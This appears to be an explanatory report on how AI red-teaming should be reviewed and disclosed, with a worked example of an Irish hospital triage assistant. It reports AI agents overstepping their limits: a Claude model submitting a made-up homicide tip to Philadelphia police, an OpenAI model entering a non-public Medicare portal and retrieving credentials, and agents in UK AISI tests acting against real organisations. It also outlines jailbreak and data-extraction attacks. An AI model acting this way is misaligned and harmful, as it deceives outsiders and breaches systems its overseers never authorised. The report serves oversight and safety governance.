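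Many AI flaws affect several companies at once. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues computed strings of odd-looking text that made openly available models answer harmful requests. The same strings also worked, to varying degrees, on commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although the researchers had no access to those models' internals. If a tester tells only one developer before publishing, the others learn about the attack at the same time as criminals do.

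Finding out which other developers to warn is also awkward. The bank's testers could try their jailbreak on five other chatbots, but the bank's authorisation doesn't cover those systems, and their developers' terms may forbid it. It is safer to send the attack to the other developers and let them test it themselves, but then more people know about it, and one of them may leak it or publish it early.

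There may also be no patch to install when the disclosure period ends. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made ChatGPT leak training data by asking it to repeat a word forever. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later. They also sent drafts to the makers of the open models they had studied. ChatGPT then began to refuse the request, but the researchers pointed out that blocking one prompt does not remove the memorised data, which a different prompt might still extract. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. A developer that has released a model's weights also cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

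*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper led by Longpre, tries to adapt the process to these conditions. Its standard report form asks for the model version, the time, the prompts needed to reproduce the flaw, the policy that the behaviour violates, and how common and severe it is. Frequency matters because an engineer may try a rarely successful jailbreak twice, see it fail, and dismiss it as a false alarm. The paper also proposes a coordination centre that would reach every company that may share a flaw and help set the timetable.

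That centre would solve whom to warn, but it would also hold working attacks on the most widely used models. It would therefore need excellent security, and probably a rule that the most dangerous details go only to the developers. The paper makes a stronger case for the common form, which would take little effort and would help even without the centre.

For now, testers have to combine several channels:

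- The developer, which may, like Anthropic, have separate addresses for jailbreaks and software flaws. A report in the wrong inbox may wait for weeks.
- The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long experience of software flaws that affect many suppliers and also accepts reports about AI.
- The CVE catalogue, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability a number. EchoLeak has one. A tendency to give biased advice would not normally qualify.
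- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Outsiders can ask a member company to pass on a report.
- California's Office of Emergency Services, which must provide a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents.
- The AI Incident Database, which publishes accounts of harm and is therefore a poor place for an unfixed attack.

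A publication date should not depend on a complete fix, since there may never be one. The bank could publish a general warning after 90 days ("an email can make this kind of assistant reveal files") so that other deployers can disconnect the assistant from sensitive records. It could hold back the exact text of the attack until the developer has made it less likely to work. For attacks that get an assistant to give weapons instructions, the exact text may never be safe to publish. The testing contract may set its own timetable, which the reviewers should check against this one.

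### The false tip in Philadelphia

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a tester has found a weakness in someone else's system. In autumn 2026, two companies instead had to report that their own models had already done something to an outside party's system.

Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. At 11:27 pm on 18 July, the model was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

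Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Whoever wrote them had evidently considered damage to computers and accounts, but not the risk of false information reaching a detective.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. The police told reporters they first heard of it on 7 October, but Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police then searched the site's records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic replied that it had shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. It thought the model had only been producing example content,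 not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but said this view might change.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the tip in a group of cases with "minimal real-world impact". That description is fair, but the outcome was due in large part to luck, because the tip was stopped by a spam filter that Anthropic did not control. If a detective had spent a week looking for a witness who did not exist, the same action would have done real harm to an investigation and perhaps to a family.

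No deadline in the table clearly applied. The model stole no data, the police saw no sign that anyone had breached their systems, and nobody was injured.

### The Australian health site

In the Australian case, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it never meant to release. It asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, then got into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. There, the model looked through technical information and source code, still searching for the figures.

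Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. The break-in happened at about 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time (18 June in California). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after the Hugging Face incident led the company to review billions of earlier runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email the next afternoon, during their daily check of the inbox.

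Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September. It told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, the same day but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The government therefore caused part of the delay, although an agency might understandably not treat an intrusion report as urgent when it arrives among public tip-offs.

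OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation. It has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

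Despite the wait, the email was inaccurate. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords and similar keys). But less than three weeks later, OpenAI wrote that the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics (quoted in Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The company still maintained that nobody's medical records had been accessed. A system's owner needs to know about accessed credentials most urgently, because it can replace them.

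The same statement named three other Australian bodies. A model obtained configuration details and logs from New South Wales's crime statistics bureau through a public mapping tool. Agents used an exposed key to query a reporting system at Victoria's health department. They tried to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare but failed.

### Where the time went

| | Philadelphia | Services Australia |
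|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | 19 June |
| Discovery | 28 September | By 12 August |
| Notice | 7 October (8 October in Anthropic's report) | 10 September |
| Event to discovery | 72 days | No more than 54 days |
| Discovery to notice | 9 or 10 days | At least 29 days |

Most of Anthropic's delay came before it knew about the tip, so a promise to notify people promptly would have made little difference. A monitor that flagged every submitted form could have caught the tip the same night. OpenAI was slow both to discover its incident and to report it. The delay of four weeks or more after discovery is harder to excuse because the company knew whose system the model had entered.

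Finding old incidents is difficult when there are many transcripts to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a July scan of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, which found three cases in which Claude had got into real systems. The scan missed some transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August, when staff were gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A first pass had flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine. An institution that checks for live connections during the test avoids having to search for them afterwards.

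Both companies said they waited because they wanted to finish investigating. Early notices can be wrong, and people stop reading them if a company sends many false alarms. But an early, incomplete notice speeds up the investigation, because the owner of the affected system holds records that the tester cannot see. Philadelphia's police found the tip and its spam label once somebody told them to look. The European rules already call for a warning after 24 hours and the details later.

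One model was making up tasks for web pages and the other was looking up health statistics. Neither test was red-teaming in the usual sense, so reviewers who examine only tests labelled "adversarial" would have missed both. The plan for notifying other systems' owners should therefore cover every test with live internet access.

The person the institution has chosen to call affected owners can aim to notify each owner within 24 hours of having good reason to think that an agent entered or misled their system. The notice should give the time, the network addresses the agent used, what it did, and which points nobody has checked yet. It should use the word "intrusion" if there was one, because OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to the inbox for vulnerabilities. The caller should also try a second route, such as the national cybersecurity agency or the duty officer's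 telephone, and keep trying until a person confirms that they understood the message.

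## How would one review work across several countries?

Suppose an Irish hospital group has built an assistant that asks patients about their symptoms, rates how urgently they need care and texts them advice. It runs on an American developer's model. Before launch, the group wants a firm from Manchester to red-team it, and two of the firm's testers live in Singapore.

The reviewers receive the firm's request on Monday 11 January 2027, four weeks before testing is due to start. The testers want to send 6,000 prompts to a copy of the assistant. They will try to make it dismiss chest pain as harmless, show one patient's record to another patient and text the wrong person.

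### The order of the questions

The reviewers start with the problems that can stop a test altogether: prohibited material, missing permission and uncontrolled effects on outsiders. These problems cause the damage that is hardest to reverse, and checking them first avoids spending time on the contract for a test that can't go ahead. Prohibited material comes first because no owner's permission can make it lawful. Permission comes next because the list of owners shows the engineers which outside connections they have to close.

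The later questions mostly settle how the test will run. The reviewers look at privacy before the contract, since the contract has to describe the data the firm will handle. They leave the notification plan until last because it needs names and record locations from the earlier steps.

| Question | Document | Who signs | What would cause refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited material | List of banned prompts and files | The group's lawyer | The test cannot work without such material |
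| Permission | Authorisation, with other owners' permissions attached | A director of the group, and a signatory for each other owner | An owner refuses, or nobody knows who owns a connected system |
| Outside effects | Containment report | An engineer from outside the test team | A message or connection can leave the copy |
| Privacy | Impact assessment, or a note of why none is needed | The director, after the data protection officer's advice | Testers would see real records where invented ones would do |
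| Ethics | Committee approval, or a note of why none is needed | The committee's chair or the research office | The test studies people and no committee has approved it |
| Staff | Welfare and cover plan | The firm's manager and each tester | Testers cannot decline, or nobody can stop the test during their shift |
| Contract | Signed contract | Both organisations | Nobody has agreed to pay for harm the assistant causes |
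| Records | Retention schedule | The records manager | Nobody can list where the copies will be |
| Notification | Contact sheet with deadlines | The person who will make the calls | That person lacks authority to call without asking first |

Work on the slow items should still begin on the first day. Somebody writes to the developer on 11 January, before the reviewers have finished with prohibited material.

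The hospital group then names one person, its medical director, to make the final decision. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, recommends in its red-teaming guide that senior management take responsibility for the exercise and that whoever plans the attacks be independent of the manager who runs the system. The group should apply the same rule to the approval, because the assistant's manager has a launch date to meet. HIQA, the Irish health regulator, also called for clear lines of accountability when it published the country's first guidance on AI in health and social care in July 2026.

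### From request to decision

The assistant accepts photographs, and the firm had planned to upload pictures of skin conditions in patients of all ages. The reviewers remove every intimate image of a child, real or generated, because testers may be breaking the law by storing a picture that a doctor can lawfully keep on file. The testers can use written descriptions and pictures of adults' arms instead.

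The hospital group, the model developer, the cloud host and the company that delivers the text messages all have to give permission. The developer replies on 25 January, approving the firm's prompts but mentioning only the firm's Manchester office. The reviewers ask the developer to add the two Singapore testers by name, because an unnamed tester could be acting without authorisation under the law of any of the four countries involved.

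The engineers then discover that the copy still uses the group's live text-message account. A phone number invented for a test patient could belong to a real person, who might receive a text telling them to go to hospital. The engineers replace the account with a dummy service that records each message and sends nothing. A colleague from another team tries to text her own phone through the assistant and confirms that nothing arrives. If the engineers could not disconnect the live account, the reviewers would refuse to allow the test.

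Privacy is simple because all the patients are invented. The ethics question becomes more complicated when the firm asks to publish a comparison of triage assistants at several hospitals. That study would have no human subjects if it used only invented patients. If it used real records, Irish regulations from 2018 would generally require an ethics committee's approval and either each patient's explicit consent or a national committee's declaration that the public interest outweighs the need for consent. The reviewers allow the firm to publish only the results from invented patients.

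A trial on real patients would be a separate project, and the group would need to submit a plan for it to a regulator under Article 60 of the AI Act, because the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. According to HIQA, Ireland's bill to establish its AI regulators had passed the upper house by 15 July 2026, so the group would have to check whether it is now law and who should receive the plan.

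The testers will spend days reading about overdoses and suicide, so the firm plans breaks and independent counselling. The time difference causes more trouble, because when a Singapore tester starts at 9 am, it is 1 am in Dublin and the people who understand the assistant are asleep. The reviewers move the start of the Singapore shift to 4 pm, which is 8 am in Dublin.

Japan AISI advises clients to consider banning subcontracting in their contracts with outside testers. If the two Singapore testers are freelancers, such a ban would exclude them, so the contract names them as exceptions. The log stays on a server in Dublin and records every time in one time zone. If real patient data appears, the firm must stop testing and tell the group within four hours, which leaves the group most of the GDPR's 72 hours to assess the breach and notify the Irish regulator if necessary.

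### The two testers in Singapore

The reviewers must also check whether anyone needs a Singapore penetration-testing licence. Trying to extract another patient's record probably counts as penetration testing, but the client is Irish. CSRO's *FAQs* (2022), from the office that issues the licences, and the practice guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) both describe the rule as covering services to "the Singapore market". However, section 24(1) of the Cybersecurity Act, as quoted by Legal Wires, bars anyone from being in the business of providing these services "to other persons" without a licence, regardless of where the customer is. The Irish job probably needs no licence, given the regulator's narrower description, but the firm should get that confirmed in writing.

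The testers' employment status may change the answer. A freelancer is in business on her own account, unlike an employee of the Manchester firm, and *Penetration Testing Service Licence*, on the government's GoBusiness licensing portal, includes both freelancers and people who support other providers. If the testers work for the firm's Singapore subsidiary, the subsidiary might cite CSRO's exemption for companies that serve only related companies. But the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2022) reports that when several companies in a group help to serve the same client, the regulator expects each to hold a licence. If a licence is needed, its holder must keep basic records of the work for at least three years, according to Rahmat Lim's *Licensing framework for cybersecurity service providers under the Cybersecurity Act 2018*, and the retention schedule would have to reflect that.

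By Friday 5 February the regulator has not replied. The medical director approves the test with the changes above and lets the Manchester testers begin on Monday. The Singapore testers may join once the licensing question has an answer. The file then looks like this:

| Country | Connection to the test | What the reviewers need | What would stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | The hospital group, its patients and the log | The director's authorisation and the privacy note | Real records without a legal basis |
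| United Kingdom | The firm and most of the testers | Permission that names each tester, and the firm's welfare plan | Material that British law forbids people to make or hold |
| Singapore | Two testers, who must obey its computer misuse law | Permission that names them, and a written answer about the licence | A licence is required and nobody has it |
| United States | The developer and its servers | The developer's approval of the methods, volume and testers | The developer refuses or withdraws approval |

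### What if the assistant gets internet access?

On 17 February, the testers ask to let the assistant look up medicines on the live internet. The director approved a copy that had no outside access, so her approval does not cover this. The reviewers only have to reopen the answers that relied on the copy being isolated.

| Approval | Reopen it? | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited material | Briefly | The assistant may fetch files that no tester chose |
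| Permission | Yes | The developer and the host agreed to an isolated test, and the websites' owners agreed to nothing |
| Outside effects | Yes, from the beginning | The assistant could submit forms or contact people |
| Privacy | Yes | Web pages contain real people's data |
| Ethics | Only if the testers will study people's replies | The assistant might contact strangers |
| Staff | The cover plan only | Somebody must watch the live connection |
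| Contract | Liability and insurance | An outsider could now suffer a loss |
| Records | Yes | The log must include network traffic |
| Notification | Yes | The plan needs a way to reach unknown owners |
| Singapore licence | No | Where the testers work and whom they serve are the same |

Old approvals need to be reviewed again, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) learned in July 2026. It had long allowed internet access in its hacking tests. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time.

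AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in 44 runs. The nine cases were not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Still, these figures are a good reason to reopen the approval when the model changes, even if every setting stays the same. The hospital group's authorisation should name the model version and lapse if the developer replaces it.

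The developer may not agree to the new plan. CyberScoop reported that, after the AISI incident, OpenAI said it would review how outsiders test its models, including their requests for internet access and their stop conditions. A developer could reasonably refuse an open test even if it had earlier approved a closed one.

The reviewers suggest that the engineers instead download the pages the assistant needs from two medicine databases, if the databases' terms allow it, and put them on a server inside the copy. The testers can then see how the assistant uses medical references, and the reviewers only have to check the downloaded files. The downloaded pages would not show how the assistant responds to a malicious website, but the testers could write one and put it on the same server.

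### Matching the review to the risk

Few tests need all nine documents. A brief check is enough when:

- the copy has no outside connection, and someone has tested that
- every patient is invented
- no prompt asks for prohibited material
- current permissions cover the people, the methods and the number of prompts
- the testers have already agreed to the kind of material they will read.

One reviewer can confirm these points on a single page within two working days. If a condition fails, the reviewer opens the questions it affects. For example, adding a new tester reopens the questions about permission and staff but not those about privacy. Agents that can act outside the copy need the full review, as does any test with real patient data. After its first round, the Manchester team could repeat the same attacks on a new version of the assistant after a brief check, if the permissions cover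 that version.

RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, worked with 39 experts on an "Access–Risk Matrix" that relates the risks of an outside evaluation to the kind of access the evaluator receives. An evaluator who can copy a model's weights needs more vetting than one who can only type prompts. In the hospital case, the assistant's access matters too. The false murder tip in Philadelphia required only a public web form. A reviewer should therefore consider what both the tester and the system can reach, and choose the review that suits the riskier of the two.

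### What published checklists leave out

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, gives useful advice on scope. It recommends stating which systems, tests and activities are excluded, and starting with riskier products such as customer-facing chatbots. Its rules of engagement include "necessary permissions from stakeholders", privacy and regulatory compliance, but do not specify who can give those permissions, which missing permission should stop the test, or what to do about systems whose owners are not stakeholders. A team could therefore satisfy every item after asking only its own managers.

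Japan AISI sets out a more detailed procedure. It divides red-teaming into 15 steps and recommends repeating the exercise after changes such as a new system prompt or further training. The process begins with a proposal, which management must approve, covering the threats, purpose, schedule, cost and team. The listed contents do not include permission from other owners, so management could approve the budget before anyone has asked the model developer for permission.

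cph-sec's practitioner handbook, *Ethics, Legal, and Stakeholder Communication*, is stricter and requires explicit written permission for every test. Newer guidance is mostly about method. OWASP released a longer manual in the summer of 2026, and NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, describes eight phases, with rules of engagement in the first. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), which contains guidance from an international network of government institutes, covers automated measurement. ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, began work in April 2025 on a specification for planning and conducting AI red-teaming. A hospital group could use any of these to design its test but would still have to add the signatures and the grounds for refusal itself.

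### Does review delay urgent safety work?

A nurse reports that the assistant told a patient with signs of a stroke to wait until Monday. If testers need nine signatures before they can reproduce the error, other patients may get the same advice in the meantime. People who object to pre-test review worry about cases like this, and they are right that a monthly committee would be dangerous here.

There seem to be no published figures on how long legal review delays red-teaming. The nearest evidence comes from two events in 2026. AISI says it stopped its highest-risk hacking tests on 28 July, after its incident, and could resume most of its evaluation work only around 1 October, about nine weeks later. Reconsidering internet access beforehand would have taken far less time, although nobody can know whether the reviewers would have reached the right answer.

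The other event supports the objection. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported on 25 September that AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request that American developers not share new models with AISI before release. The request had apparently kept AISI from testing new models for weeks. An internal time limit would not have helped, because the decision was not AISI's or the companies' alone.

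Institutions can do more about their own delays. The hospital group can approve a class of tests in advance, such as any prompts about symptoms that named staff send to the isolated copy. Tests based on the nurse's report fall within that class, so they can start within the hour. The group can also switch off the assistant during testing, which protects patients better than faster testing would.

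For other tests, the group can set a limit of two working days for a brief check and ten for a full review. If a brief check runs late, the test can go ahead as long as an engineer has confirmed the isolation and the permissions are on file. A late full review should go to the medical director for a decision, because a lawyer's failure to reply does not make an agent safe. The limits cannot bind the developer or a regulator, so either may take longer, but the group can reduce that delay by negotiating permission to test when it buys access to the model.

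A related complaint is that lawyers will use the review to block findings they don't want. They have a motive, since CMS warns that both doing and neglecting red-teaming can raise questions of product liability. ITLawCo, a legal consultancy, promotes separate legal and business tests to protect privilege, with lawyers involved from the first day. This gives lawyers influence over what gets tested and who hears about it.

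The group can limit that influence by letting its lawyers decide whether a test is lawful but giving them no say over whether its likely result is welcome. When they refuse a test, they must identify the law, system or person at risk and describe a change that would make the test acceptable, if there is one. The possibility of liability is not a sufficient reason to refuse, since almost any useful test could create it.

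Testers can appeal to a board member who manages neither the lawyers nor the assistant, and who must answer within three working days. The board also receives a list of refused tests every quarter, so it would notice if the lawyers kept refusing tests on one subject. The board member can overrule a lawyer's caution about embarrassment, cost or an unlikely lawsuit, but cannot consent on another owner's behalf or permit prohibited material.
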